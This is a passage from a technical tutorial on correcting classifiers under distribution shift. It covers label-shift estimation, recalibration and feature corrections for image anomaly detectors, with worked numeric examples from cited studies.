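The classifier can be inaccurate or badly calibrated, but the prevalence estimate is then noisier. With two classes, the correction divides any error in the flagged share by the difference between sensitivity and false-positive rate. With 1,000 new patients, the standard error is about 1.1 percentage points for the classifier above, but it would be about 16 points for one that flags 50% of ill patients and 40% of healthy ones. Adding patients doesn't remove the error from wrong assumed rates. If the false-positive rate were 6% instead of 5%, the same 9% flagged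 share would imply a prevalence of only 3.6%.

Lipton and colleagues' estimates converged faster on handwritten digits than those of a kernel method, which could handle only about 8,000 examples. The researchers then retrained the classifier with more weight on the classes that had become more common, which improved its predictions on the shifted data.

A flag says nothing about how confident the classifier was. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, use each patient's predicted probability instead. Their procedure is an instance of expectation-maximisation (EM), a general method for fitting a model when some of the data, here the diagnoses, are missing:

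1. Take the old prevalence as the first estimate.
2. Apply the prior-probability correction to every new patient, with the current estimate as the new prevalence.
3. Average the corrected probabilities to get the next estimate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

To apply EM to the example, we give every flagged patient a probability of 1.8% and everyone else 0.01%, the correct values at the old prevalence. The estimated prevalence is 0.17% after one round, 0.28% after two and 3.8% after ten, and it settles at 4.7%. This matches the confusion-matrix result because both methods use the same information here. With a finer range of probabilities, EM would have more information to use. Saerens and colleagues report that the gain in accuracy can be significant, and Latinne, Saerens and Decaestecker give evidence for this from a remote-sensing problem with several classes.

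The repetition is necessary because the first round only averages the classifier's original predictions. *Unsupervised Recalibration* (Ziegler and Czyż, 2019) proves that for a calibrated two-class classifier under label shift, this average changes less than the prevalence does, however large the sample. In the example, the average reaches only 0.17% when the true prevalence is 4.7%.

Ziegler and Czyż's own method estimates the new prevalence from the distribution of the predictions. It divides the predicted probabilities into a few bins and measures, on labelled data, how often each class falls into each bin. It then finds the prevalence that makes the bin counts in the new data most likely. An optional penalty keeps the estimate near the old prevalence when the new sample is small. Finally, the method applies the prior-probability correction with the estimated prevalence.

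### Why EM needs calibrated probabilities

EM assumes that the predicted probabilities were correct under the old conditions, but neural networks' probabilities often aren't. In *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2020) therefore calibrate them first on held-out labelled data. The usual method, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw outputs by a single number T, which makes the predictions more or less confident. Their bias-corrected version also adds a constant for each class. For two classes, it turns the log-odds z into z/T + b, with T and b chosen to fit the held-out labels.

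They then find the class shares that maximise the likelihood of the new data. For two classes, if pₖ is the calibrated probability for patient k, this means choosing q to maximise

Σₖ log[ q pₖ/π + (1 − q)(1 − pₖ)/(1 − π) ].

Alexandari and colleagues prove that the corresponding function is concave for any number of classes, so EM can't get stuck at a local maximum worse than the best one.

The old prevalence π in this formula should be the average calibrated prediction on the held-out data, even if that differs slightly from the share of positive labels. Otherwise, EM estimates a change in prevalence when there hasn't been one. This matters a great deal when calibration leaves a systematic bias. Alexandari and colleagues compared the two choices of π on eye images graded for diabetic retinopathy, where they changed the share of healthy eyes from 73% to 50% or 90%. With ordinary temperature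 scaling and π taken from the labels, the correction reduced accuracy by about 65 percentage points in one case and 92 in the other. With π taken from the average prediction, it raised accuracy by about 2 points. With bias-corrected scaling, accuracy rose by roughly 4 points for either choice of π.

They also compared the estimators on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Under a strong shift with 2,000 examples, the median squared error of EM's estimated prevalence ratios was 0.0105 without calibration and 0.0004 with bias-corrected scaling. The best confusion-matrix methods stayed near 0.003. With 100 classes, a mild shift and enough data, however, a regularised confusion-matrix method was slightly better than EM.

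In *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020) explain these results. They prove that maximum likelihood is consistent if the classifier is calibrated on the old data and its confusion matrix, computed from its predicted probabilities, is invertible. The estimate's error comes partly from the limited number of new examples and partly from miscalibration, and collecting more examples reduces only the first part.

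In one example, two classes are equally common in training and the classifier has only two possible outputs. Suppose the classifier is right 84% of the time but assigns its predictions 90% probability, and the prevalence then falls to 10%. Maximum likelihood will estimate the new prevalence at about 16%, no matter how many unlabelled examples it uses. The classifier makes more false alarms than its probabilities imply, so the estimator counts some of them as cases.

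In Garg and colleagues' experiments, maximum likelihood had between a tenth and a half of the squared error of confusion-matrix inversion. The advantage disappeared when they restricted maximum likelihood to the information in the confusion matrix, so the advantage came from using finer-grained probabilities.

*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) improves on EM by processing the examples in order of confidence. The method counts the predicted classes of the most confident examples to get a first estimate. It then goes through the rest from most to least confident, correcting each prediction with the current estimate and adding the resulting class to the count. On CIFAR-10 with bias-corrected scaling, a moderate shift and 2,500 held-out examples, it reduced the mean squared error from 0.00123 to 0.00057. On handwritten digits with ordinary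 temperature scaling, it was slightly worse than EM.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from experiments that create the shift by resampling a labelled data set. Resampling changes the class shares but not the distribution of images within each class, so label shift holds by construction. In the retinopathy test, Alexandari and colleagues also kept the relative shares of the disease grades fixed. A real outbreak may change how severe the typical case is, which would alter the distribution of inputs within a single "ill" class. Zhang and colleagues leave such relaxed forms of label shift to future work. The experiments therefore measure how well the estimators work under label shift, but they provide very little evidence about how often label shift holds.

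### The same flagged share under a nuisance shift

Suppose the prevalence stays at 0.1%, but a new X-ray machine produces slightly brighter images, which raises the false-positive rate from 5% to 8.9%. The classifier again flags 9% of patients. Its scores are now too high, but the label-shift correction would raise them further by adding 3.9 to every log-odds. A combination of the two changes could also produce the same 9%, since every false-positive rate between 5% and 8.9% has a corresponding prevalence between 0.1% and 4.7% that gives this result.

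If the scores of healthy and ill patients each follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, a false-positive rate of 5% and a sensitivity of 90% mean that the two groups' average scores are 2.93 apart. The new machine adds about 0.3 to every score, which raises the log-odds by 0.9. Re-centring subtracts this increase. For the same patient, the two corrections therefore give odds that differ by a factor of nearly 120.

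The old threshold corresponds to a 0.17% probability of pneumonia. If the clinic keeps flagging everyone above that probability, the results for 10,000 patients are roughly as follows.

| Correction | Outbreak (471 ill): missed | Outbreak: false alarms | New machine (10 ill): missed | New machine: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 480 | 0.6 | 890 |
| Label-shift correction | 2 | 3,600 | 0 | 4,900 |
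| Re-centring | 77 | 250 | 1 | 500 |

If the clinic mistakes an outbreak for a change of machine, it misses 77 ill patients instead of 2. Mistaking a change of machine for an outbreak leads it to flag half of all healthy patients and find at most one more case. When missed cases matter most and the flagged share has risen, the label-shift correction is therefore the safer choice if the clinic can examine 4,900 healthy people.

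Lipton and colleagues recommend their method as one of the first things to try even when label shift doesn't hold. The new machine shows why this is risky. Their test for label shift compares the distribution of predictions before and after. It can also detect other kinds of shift, which they present as a useful by-product, so a positive result doesn't tell the clinic which correction to use.

The full scores carry more information than the flags. In the outbreak, 2.3% of patients score more than 3 above the old healthy average, compared with 0.4% after the change of machine, and a sample of 1,000 patients would be enough to show the difference. But this comparison rules out only a machine change that shifts everyone's score equally. If the new machine produced a strong artefact in about one healthy patient in twenty, the scores could look exactly like those in an outbreak, just as students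 pasting exploit code could look like an attack in the text monitor's scores.

Confirmatory tests on twenty flagged patients would quickly distinguish an outbreak from a change of machine. In an outbreak, 47% of flagged patients are ill, so the tests would find about nine cases. After a change of machine, only about 1% are ill, so the tests would most likely find none.

### When the estimated prevalence falls

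The label-shift correction becomes dangerous for a monitor when the flagged share falls, because it lowers every probability. If a downward offset caused the fall, the correction adds to the error. Chance alone can cause the same problem when positives are rare. In an ordinary week, the clinic's classifier should flag 5.1% of patients. Any share below 5% gives a negative estimate of prevalence, which Lipton and colleagues' method replaces with zero. With 1,000 patients, this happens in more than 40% of weeks in which nothing has changed. A clinic that applied the correction automatically would then conclude that nobody could have pneumonia. Lipton and colleagues suggest correcting only after a test has found a shift, and Ziegler and Czyż's penalty also helps.

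Even when the prevalence really has fallen, the correction can increase accuracy by almost never predicting the rare class. Ziegler and Czyż applied their correction to 57,742 pictures of beetles and butterflies, using an existing image classifier that they had calibrated on 200 pictures, 100 of each. Beetles made up 11% of the new pictures. Averaging the classifier's predictions gave an estimate of 23% to 27%, while their method gave at most 17%. They had also reduced the new pictures to between 30 and 200 pixels, so the label shift came with a loss of image quality. That loss and the small calibration set may each explain some of the remaining error.

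Accuracy rose from 82.6% to 89.3% on the smallest pictures and from 87.9% to 92.6% on the largest. However, the published accuracy and precision figures imply that the share of beetles detected fell from roughly half to about a tenth on the smallest pictures, and from about 80% to 50% on the largest. Always answering "butterfly" would have been almost as accurate on the smallest pictures. Ziegler and Czyż acknowledge that their method sacrifices performance on rare classes to improve it on common ones.

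Zhang and colleagues found the same trade-off. Under their most extreme shift, correcting the predictions slightly increased accuracy, but recall (the share of each class that the classifier identifies correctly), averaged over the classes, dropped significantly. Under milder shifts, accuracy hardly changed. They conclude that current methods of adapting a classifier to new class shares don't reliably improve it, even when the estimate of those shares is good.

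Part of the problem is that these experiments assign each input to its most probable class, which treats a missed beetle and a false alarm as equally bad. If a missed case is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the operator should flag every input with a probability above 1%. When the estimated prevalence correctly falls, this rule will still miss more cases per hundred positives, but only where avoiding the false alarms matters more. If the estimate is too low, the rule will miss cases that the operator would have wanted to catch despite the extra false alarms.

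## Image systems under new cameras, lighting and corruption

Re-centring and the prior-probability correction both act on a classifier's final score, so they can't improve its ROC curve. Correcting the features that a network computes before the score can change how inputs rank, so it can repair damage that changing the threshold can't. However, it can also erase the evidence for the label. Researchers have developed many such corrections for image systems, where a new camera or a dimmer lamp changes nearly every pixel while the objects stay the same.

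### Re-estimating batch-normalisation statistics

Many image networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which standardise each channel (a feature that the network computes at every position in the image). For a channel value x, the layer outputs

y = γ(x − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β.

During training, the network stores the mean μ and variance σ² and sets the constants γ and β. The small number ε prevents division by zero.

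Suppose a normalisation layer stores a channel's mean μ and standard deviation σ, and a new camera changes every value in the channel from x to ax + c, where a is positive. The new values have mean aμ + c and standard deviation aσ. If the operator replaces the stored statistics with these, the layer computes (ax + c − aμ − c)/(aσ), which equals (x − μ)/σ, as before the change. The operator needs only unlabelled images to estimate the two new statistics. The same arithmetic, which re-centres and rescales each channel separately, can re-standardise the activations that a language-model probe reads.

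Li, Wang and colleagues introduced this idea in 2016 as adaptive batch normalisation. With few images, however, the new statistics are noisy. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, therefore mixed them with the old ones:

μ̄ = (N μ_old + n μ_new)/(N + n),

and likewise for the variance. Here n is the number of new images, and N is the number of images that the old statistics count for. With N = 16, a batch of 8 new images gets a weight of one third and a batch of 64 gets 80%.

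They tested this on ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with 15 kinds of artificial corruption, such as noise, blur and fog. The usual measure is the error relative to that of an older network, averaged over the corruptions. Re-estimating the statistics reduced this relative error from 76.7% to 62.2% for a standard network, and even a single new image helped. Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating prediction-time batch normalization for robustness under covariate shift*, used the statistics of each incoming batch and reached 60.3%. They found that the method worked less well under more natural shifts and gave mixed results with pre-trained networks.

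The method can fail when a batch has an unusual mix of classes because, like re-centring, it corrects for a change in prevalence as if it were an offset. Suppose a channel averages −1 for cats and +1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.5 within each class, and the network separates the two at zero. In a balanced batch, 2.3% of dogs fall on the cat side. If the batch contains only dogs, its mean is +1, and subtracting that mean puts half of the dogs on the cat side. If the batch is 90% dogs, 34% of the dogs still fall on the cat side.

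Mixing in the old statistics limits this damage. With N = 16 and a batch of eight dogs, the mean moves a third of the way to the batch mean, so about 9% of dogs fall on the wrong side instead of 50%. But the same mix removes only a third of a real offset.

### A running correction to the class scores

Many newer image models use layer normalisation, which calculates the mean and variance separately for each input, so they have no stored statistics to replace. One of them is CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching images with text. It classifies a photograph by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and choosing the closest. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Local Margin Restoration for Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models*, observed that CLIP's predictions concentrate on a few classes when images are corrupted. Part of their remedy is an additive correction to the score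 of each class, which they update after every batch:

bₜ = bₜ₋₁ − η log ūₜ.

Here ūₜ is a running average of the probability that each class receives, and η is 0.05. The method then subtracts the mean of b over the classes, because adding the same number to every score does not change the predictions. If one class receives twice as much probability as another, its score falls by about 0.035 relative to the other at each step.

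On its own, this correction raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 24.5% to 28.1%, and on CIFAR-10-C, a corrupted version of CIFAR-10, from 61.1% to 67.1%. The full method also adjusts some of the network's parameters after each batch, to separate the most plausible classes from their nearest rivals. It reached 36.1% on ImageNet-C with batches of 64 images and 34.7% with single images. The adjustment needs safeguards because each update can reinforce classes the model already tends to predict. Without safeguards, it lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10-C to 58.2%. Under four broader shifts, including drawings and sketches, the full method raised average accuracy by only 3.6 points, compared with 11.6 on ImageNet-C.

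The correction stops changing only when log ū is the same for every class, that is, when every class receives the same probability on average. It therefore assumes that the classes are equally common, which is true of CIFAR-10-C but not of a factory where few parts are defective.

Suppose a detector's scores follow N(0,1) for good parts and N(3,1) for defective ones, and its probabilities are calibrated for equal numbers of each. It flags parts that score above 1.5, which include 6.7% of good parts and 93% of defective ones. If 5% of parts are defective and nothing has shifted, the correction still raises the predicted probability of a defect until it averages 50% across all parts. The threshold then falls to about 0.08, and the detector flags 47% of good parts. A monitor for rare harm would therefore produce far too many false alarms. If most inputs became harmful, the same rule would raise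 the threshold, and the monitor would miss more cases.

### Matching covariances

Industrial inspection usually avoids the problem of class balance by training only on good parts. A frozen network computes a feature vector for each patch in a grid over the image, and an anomaly detector scores each patch by how far its features are from the stored features of normal patches. If the lighting changes, the features of good parts also move away from the stored ones, and those parts start to look defective.

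Batch normalisation treats each channel separately, so it can't correct a change in how channels vary together. CORAL, which Sun, Feng and Saenko introduced in 2016, also matches the covariances. In the version that Han, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested in *SPARC*, a new feature vector f becomes

(f − μ_new) C_new^(−1/2) C_old^(1/2) + μ_old,

where C is the covariance matrix. The first factor removes the new spreads and correlations, and the second restores the old ones. For a single feature, this is the same as re-standardising it.

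Han and colleagues compared these corrections with their own method, SPARC, using eight new images checked to be normal. The table gives the average change for three detectors on two benchmarks with deliberate shifts. MVTec AD 2 has eight kinds of product under unseen lighting, and AeBAD-S has aero-engine blades with new backgrounds, lighting and viewpoints. Image AUROC is calculated over whole images, and the localisation score measures how much of each defective region a detector finds while marking at most 30% of normal pixels as defective.

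| Correction | Image AUROC, points | Localisation, points |
|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation, new statistics only | −0.5 | +2.1 |
| Batch normalisation, old and new mixed (N = 16) | +1.5 | +4.0 |
| CORAL | +1.8 | −2.8 |
| SPARC | +12.9 | +3.4 |

The averages include some large losses. On AeBAD-S, using only the new statistics reduced the PatchCore detector's image AUROC by 9.3 points. Estimating those statistics from every normal image in the test set still reduced it by 7.2 points, so the small sample was not the main problem.

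CORAL also gave almost the same results for most detectors whether it used eight images or all of them. Han and colleagues conclude that errors in estimating the covariances from so few images can't explain its weak performance. A likely reason is that their version hardly uses the covariances. They scaled every feature vector to length 1, so the total variance over all dimensions is at most 1. They then added 1 to each diagonal entry of both covariance matrices, a common way to stabilise the calculation. This outweighs nearly all the real variance, so the method does little more than replace the new mean with the old one. The comparison is therefore better evidence about subtracting an average than about matching covariances.

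In one case, correcting the features changed how a detector ranked images. On RAD, a benchmark without a deliberate shift, the detector SPADE had an image AUROC of 28.9%, so it usually ranked normal images above defective ones. CORAL raised the AUROC to 91.4%.

### Removing the directions in which normal images differ

Han and colleagues argue that a fixed offset is not enough because nuisance features vary from image to image. Suppose one direction in feature space represents brightness and another represents texture. Uneven lighting moves normal patches by between −3 and +3 along the brightness direction, with an average of zero. A scratch moves a patch by 1 along the texture direction. A bright normal patch can then be at distance 3 from the stored normal features, while a scratched patch in average light is at distance 1. Subtracting the average shift doesn't change these distances because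 the average is zero. Ignoring the brightness direction reduces the normal patch's distance to 0 and leaves the scratched patch's at 1, so the scratched patch is correctly ranked as more abnormal.

SPARC estimates such directions from k normal images from the new conditions, where k is at most 8. At each position in the grid, it does the following:

1. Average the k feature vectors to obtain μ̄.
2. Subtract μ̄ from each vector. The differences add up to zero, so they span at most k − 1 directions, which form the columns of a matrix V.
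3. Replace the feature vector f of every later image with f − VVᵀ(f − μ̄).

Correcting with eight images removes up to seven feature directions at each position, out of 1,536 for PatchCore. Each position has its own directions because a lamp may affect the edge of a part differently from its interior. Most of the detectors compare new images with stored training features, so the correction removes the same directions from those features too.

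With eight images, PatchCore's image AUROC rose from 68.7% to 83.6% on MVTec AD 2 and from 64.1% to 66.3% on AeBAD-S. The gain on MVTec AD 2 was only 3.5 points with two images and 7.8 with four. Across seven detectors and both benchmarks, the gain averaged 13.8 points. On two benchmarks without a deliberate shift, the changes were mostly small and included both gains and losses.

However, the test was easier than factory use would be. MVTec AD 2 contains several photographs of the same scene under different lighting, so the eight reference images and the test images could show the same objects. When Han and colleagues removed every photograph of a reference scene from the test, PatchCore gained 0.6 points instead of 14.8, and the average gain of the seven detectors on this benchmark fell from about 18 points to under 2. Most of the original improvement probably came from removing the features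 of particular normal objects, so that those objects looked less anomalous when they reappeared. Han and colleagues regard the original test as closer to the intended use, but the stricter test is the better guide if each part passes the camera only once.

The evidence against fixed offsets is also limited, because one of the experiments may not have tested them. Han and colleagues subtracted only the mean of the reference images at each position, and average image AUROC fell by 6.6 points. But the AUROC of PaDiM, which models each position separately, did not change. This suggests that they subtracted the same mean from the training features and the new ones, which would leave any offset between them in place. CORAL is closer to a real test, though it uses a single offset for all positions. It made PatchCore and PaDiM worse on MVTec AD 2 and slightly better at detection on AeBAD-S.

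### When the removed variation is the evidence

In the example above, a burn that only darkens the surface would move a patch along the brightness direction. Once SPARC has removed that direction, the burnt patch looks normal. The operator can't discover this from the reference images, because they contain no burns. The images also don't show whether two normal parts differ because of the lighting or because no two walnuts are alike. Han and colleagues state that their matrix of reference features "cannot separate deployment nuisance from intrinsic variation among normal images", and SPARC treats every difference among the images as nuisance.

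They measured how much defect evidence lies in the removed directions. On MVTec AD 2, these directions contained 11.9% of the squared distance between defective patches and the reference mean. On VisA, which has no deliberate shift, they contained 19.5%. Seven random directions would contain less than 0.5%. Removing the measured directions still helped on MVTec AD 2, where the gap between the average distances of defective and normal patches grew by 52%. On VisA, the gap grew by only 0.3%, which did little to offset the lost defect evidence. The damage can be larger in individual cases. With one of the eight networks they tried, PatchCore's image AUROC on RAD fell from 90.5% to 74.2%.

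Defects among the reference images make the correction less useful, because it then removes similar defects from later images. When Han and colleagues replaced three of the eight normal images on MVTec AD 2 with defective ones, PatchCore's gain fell from 14.8 to 2.6 points. With four, it became a loss of 1.7 points, and localisation got worse with only two. They suggest that an operator might be able to skip checking the reference images if defects are rare, but they have not tested this on an unfiltered stream. If 1% of parts are defective and defects are independent, eight random images include at least one defect about 8% of the time. At 5%, this rises to 34%. But a worn tool can damage many parts in a row, which could fill the reference sample with defects just when the inspector most needs the detector.

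### Nuisance directions from controlled changes

Changing the lighting of the same image helps an operator separate the effects of lighting from differences between objects. *NFAD* (Cao, Nghiem and colleagues, 2026) does this using only normal training images and none from the new conditions. It alters each image's brightness, contrast, colour and shading, or replaces its background, and records how the image's features change. Because the object stays the same, its own features largely cancel out when the two sets of features are subtracted. For each of the two kinds of change, *NFAD* keeps the 16 directions in which the features change most, which gives a matrix V with 32 directions out of 768.

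The detector uses a second network trained to reproduce the frozen network's features on normal images. The residual r, the difference between the two networks' features, is large where an image looks abnormal. NFAD replaces r with r − VVᵀr before it scores the image.

On AeBAD-S, Cao and colleagues trained on 521 normal images and tested on 1,639. The complete method achieved an image AUROC of 91.0%, compared with 86.7% without the projection, which was already above the best competing detector's 84.6%. AUROC was 95.6% with new backgrounds and 91.7% with new lighting, but 86.0% with new viewpoints, which the controlled changes did not imitate.

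The improvement from 86.7% to 91.0% still leaves many defects undetected. If scores in both classes were normally distributed with equal spread, the share of defects detected at a 1% false-positive rate would rise from about 23% to 33%.

Knowing which changes were nuisance contributed little to this improvement. When Cao and colleagues instead took the directions from the ordinary variation of features within images, AUROC was 90.5%. Their measurements suggest this is because a direction can respond to a change of lighting and also be one of the main directions that distinguish a defect. On AeBAD-S, the 32 directions contained 42% of the squared residual in both defective and normal patches, compared with 4% for random directions. They also contained 58% of the difference between the average defective residual and the average normal one.

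This problem is more serious than the one with SPARC's reference images, because identifying nuisance features more accurately can't solve it. The linear model in the first section assumed that signal and nuisance features occupy separate coordinates. Here they share many coordinates, so removing the nuisance necessarily removes some of the signal.

The projection improves detection because it shrinks defective and normal residuals by similar proportions. The ratio of defective to normal residuals changed by about 5% or less in each of the four test conditions, falling slightly in three. But the projection removed 52% of the squared residual in normal patches with new backgrounds, compared with 40% when nothing had shifted. It therefore lowers the scores of normal images most where the background has raised them, which makes images from different conditions easier to compare.

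Locating a defect depends more on the evidence within each image than detecting one does. Increasing the number of directions from 8 to 32 per kind of change raised image AUROC from 89.8% to 91.4% but reduced the localisation score from 91.1% to 90.0%. Cao and colleagues therefore use a gentler correction for localisation. It keeps the quarter of the directions that vary most locally, and it removes less of the others when the residual is concentrated in a small area. They reason that lighting usually affects a whole image, while a defect affects a small part of it. The gentler correction would not protect a defect that covers the whole surface, such as a uniform discolouration.

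Average results also hide differences between products. On MVTec AD, an older benchmark with 15 product categories, the share of the defect direction inside the removed subspace ranged from 50% for transistors to 82% for metal grids. A factory that has kept images of past defects can apply the projection to them and see which kinds become harder to detect. It can't do this check with normal images alone, or for a kind of defect that has never occurred.

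## Nuisance features that are correlated with the label

A nuisance feature may predict the label well in training and then stop doing so, as probably happened with SpamAssassin's date rule. Suppose hospitals A and B supply equal numbers of chest scans for training. Hospital A has a lung clinic, and 80% of its scans show pneumonia, compared with 20% at hospital B. Each hospital's scanner leaves recognisable traces in the images, so the classifier makes fewer errors if it learns to raise the scores of scans from A and lower those of scans from B. Then the lung clinic moves to hospital B. The scanner traces and the signs of pneumonia look the same and are as common as before, but the classifier now uses the traces to adjust scores in the wrong direction.

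### Why a single offset cannot correct the error

Suppose the signs of pneumonia in a scan add up to a value s. At both hospitals, s follows N(0,1) for healthy patients and N(2,1) for ill ones, so it contributes 2s − 2 to the log-odds of pneumonia. The classifier adds 1.39 to this for scans from A and subtracts 1.39 for scans from B, then flags patients whose estimated probability of pneumonia exceeds 50%. The table shows the results for 1,000 patients before and after the clinic moves.

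| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 100 patients, then 400; 38% flagged | 400 patients, then 100; 4.5% flagged |
| Ill | 400 patients, then 100; 4.5% missed | 100 patients, then 400; 38% missed |

The error rate in each cell stays the same, because the scans within a cell haven't changed. But the two cells with high error rates grow from 200 patients to 800. Accuracy falls from 89% to 69%, whereas the accuracy of a classifier that ignored the hospital would stay at 84%.

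Re-centring has no effect here. Half of the patients are still ill and half of the scans still come from A, so the average score doesn't move and the estimated offset is zero. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms at A but miss even more ill patients at B, and a lower one would do the reverse. The old threshold is already the best single threshold for accuracy. AUROC has fallen from 0.96 to 0.76, below the 0.92 that the signs of pneumonia would achieve alone.

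A working correction has to move the scores at the two hospitals in opposite directions. Applying the prior-probability correction to each hospital separately subtracts 2.77 from the log-odds at A and adds 2.77 at B, which brings accuracy back to 89%. If the operator knows where each scan was taken, they can estimate each hospital's prevalence with the methods for ordinary label shift. Otherwise, they also have to infer the nuisance feature from the image.

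### Estimating how often each combination occurs

Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Invariance*, treat the label and the nuisance feature as one combined label. In the example, it has four values, one for each cell of the table. They assume that inputs with the same label and the same nuisance value are distributed as before, and that only the frequencies of the combinations change. This is the label-shift assumption applied to the combined label, so the same estimators work. Their method has four steps:

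1. Train a classifier to predict the combination, using examples labelled with both the class and the nuisance feature.
2. Calibrate its probabilities on held-out labelled data with bias-corrected scaling.
3. Run EM on unlabelled inputs from the new conditions to estimate how common each combination now is.
4. Multiply each combination's probability by its new frequency divided by its old one, rescale the results to add up to 1, and sum over the values of the nuisance feature.

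A scan might contain equally strong evidence for and against pneumonia, with scanner traces that indicate hospital A with a probability of 75%. The classifier gives 60% to "ill at A", 15% to "healthy at A", 5% to "ill at B" and 20% to "healthy at B", so the probability of pneumonia is 65%. After the clinic moves, "ill at A" and "healthy at B" are a quarter as common as before, and the other two combinations are four times as common. The reweighted probabilities, in the same order, are 15%, 60%, 20% and 5%, so the probability of pneumonia falls to 35%.

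Reweighting can't help if the classifier learned only the nuisance feature and ignores the signal features. This may happen when the nuisance feature is strongly correlated with the label. Sun and colleagues therefore train the classifier as if all combinations of label and nuisance feature were equally common, then convert its predictions back to the real training frequencies before calibration.

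Sun and colleagues tested the method on coloured digits. As in Sanyal and colleagues' experiment, the task was to tell low digits from high ones, with colour as the nuisance feature. Colour and label were strongly correlated in training, and the 21 test sets ranged from complete correlation in one direction to complete correlation in the other. The ordinary classifier's AUROC fell steadily as the correlation moved away from its training value, while the AUROC of classifiers trained to ignore colour stayed about level. The adapted classifier did better than both at either extreme. It matched the classifiers trained to ignore colour when colour and label were independent, since colour then carries no information about the label. Sun and colleagues adapted the classifier on batches of 64 or 512 unlabelled images, and the larger batches gave results closer to those obtained with the true frequencies.

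The results were similar on CheXpert, a set of 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients. The task was to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), and the nuisance feature was the patient's sex. A simple classifier recognised sex more easily than effusion, with AUROCs of 0.97 and 0.86. When Sun and colleagues left out the calibration step, the method performed much worse with the frequencies estimated by EM than with the true ones, which suggests that EM is the part of the method that most needs calibrated probabilities.

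As in most label-shift experiments, the researchers created both shifts by resampling, which guaranteed that the assumption held. They acknowledge that relying on this assumption is a central weakness of the method in practice. Including more nuisance features makes the assumption more plausible but multiplies the number of combinations, each of which needs enough examples.

Results are less favourable on four standard benchmarks. In these, models predict a celebrity's hair colour (with sex as the nuisance feature), the type of a bird, whether one sentence implies another (negation words), and whether a comment is toxic (mention of a minority group). In the table, the average accuracies come from models tuned for average accuracy, and the worst-group accuracies come from models tuned for the worst group. The worst group is the combination of label and nuisance feature on which a model is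 least accurate.

| Benchmark | Average: ordinary training | Average: adapted | Worst group: before adaptation | Worst group: after adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (hair colour) | 95.9% | 95.6% | 84.7% | 51.3% |
| Waterbirds (bird type) | 93.2% | 95.2% | 88.4% | 93.7% |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | 82.7% | 82.6% | 76.3% | 63.8% |
| CivilComments (toxicity) | 88.0% | 85.0% | 79.3% | 74.9% |

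Average accuracy rose only on Waterbirds, where unusual combinations of bird and background were much more common in the test set. The frequencies in CelebA and MultiNLI hardly changed, so there was little to correct. But accuracy on CelebA's worst group fell sharply, which could have happened even with a good frequency estimate. As with Ziegler and Czyż's beetles, the correction favours average accuracy over accuracy on the rare combination.

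The method also requires nuisance labels in training, though a second classifier can fill in many of them. With about 94% of these labels missing, average accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point on CelebA but by nearly 5 points on CivilComments. Worst-group accuracy on CivilComments dropped from 79.3% to 66.6%. Sun and colleagues conclude that accuracy barely drops, which understates the loss on CivilComments.

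### Re-fitting nuisance features to pseudo-labels

*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (Eastwood, Singh and colleagues, 2023) introduced Stable Feature Boosting (SFB), which needs no nuisance labels. It needs labelled training data from several sets of conditions, such as different hospitals, to separate stable features from unstable ones. A feature is stable if the probability of the label given that feature is the same under all conditions, and unstable if this probability changes. The unstable features are the nuisance features of this section.

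A predictor that uses only stable features should still work under the new conditions. SFB applies this predictor to unlabelled inputs and uses its predictions as provisional labels, or pseudo-labels. It then trains a new classifier to predict the pseudo-labels from the unstable features alone. Re-fitting the combined classifier to the pseudo-labels wouldn't work, because the stable predictor already reproduces them perfectly, so the best fit would ignore the unstable features.

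Pseudo-labels contain errors, so SFB has to correct the new classifier's output. Let h₀ be the share of negative inputs with a negative pseudo-label, h₁ the share of positive inputs with a positive one, and p the probability that an input with certain unstable features is truly positive. Let q be the probability of a positive pseudo-label for such an input. If the errors don't depend on the unstable features once the label is known, p follows from q by the same calculation that gave the prevalence of pneumonia from the share of patients flagged:

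p = (q + h₀ − 1)/(h₀ + h₁ − 1).

With q = 0.7, h₀ = 0.8 and h₁ = 0.9, this gives 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71. The correction is small here because q is near the value at which it has no effect. It is larger towards the ends of the range. If no such inputs were positive, 20% would still have positive pseudo-labels, so the formula converts q = 0.2 to 0. Likewise, it converts q = 0.9 to 1.

SFB estimates h₀ and h₁ without new labels. In the theory, a pseudo-label is a random draw, positive with the probability that the stable predictor gives. If that predictor is calibrated, h₁ equals its average squared probability divided by its average probability. An analogous formula for the negative class gives h₀. Finally, SFB adds the log-odds from the stable and unstable features and subtracts the log-odds of the prevalence, which would otherwise count twice.

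Coloured digits show why the correction is necessary. In Eastwood and colleagues' version, random label errors mean that the digit's shape indicates the label correctly only 75% of the time. An ideal shape predictor therefore outputs a probability of 75% or 25%, which makes h₀ and h₁ both 0.625 when the classes are equally common. Suppose colour indicates the new label correctly 90% of the time. The re-fitted classifier outputs only 60% for digits whose colour indicates a positive label. This is weaker evidence than shape's 75%, so using colour never changes a decision. The correction raises the 60% to the true 90%, and colour then decides whenever it disagrees with shape.

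The theorem behind SFB guarantees that the combined classifier approaches the best possible one as the unlabelled sample grows, provided that

- the stable features are really stable, and the predictor based on them is calibrated;
- stable and unstable features are independent of each other once the label is known;
- the stable features predict the label at least slightly better than chance under the new conditions;
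- the re-fitted classifier learns the pseudo-label probabilities correctly.

The predictor's accuracy matters least. If the predictor is only slightly better than chance, h₀ + h₁ − 1 is close to zero and the correction is noisy, but a larger unlabelled sample compensates for the noise.

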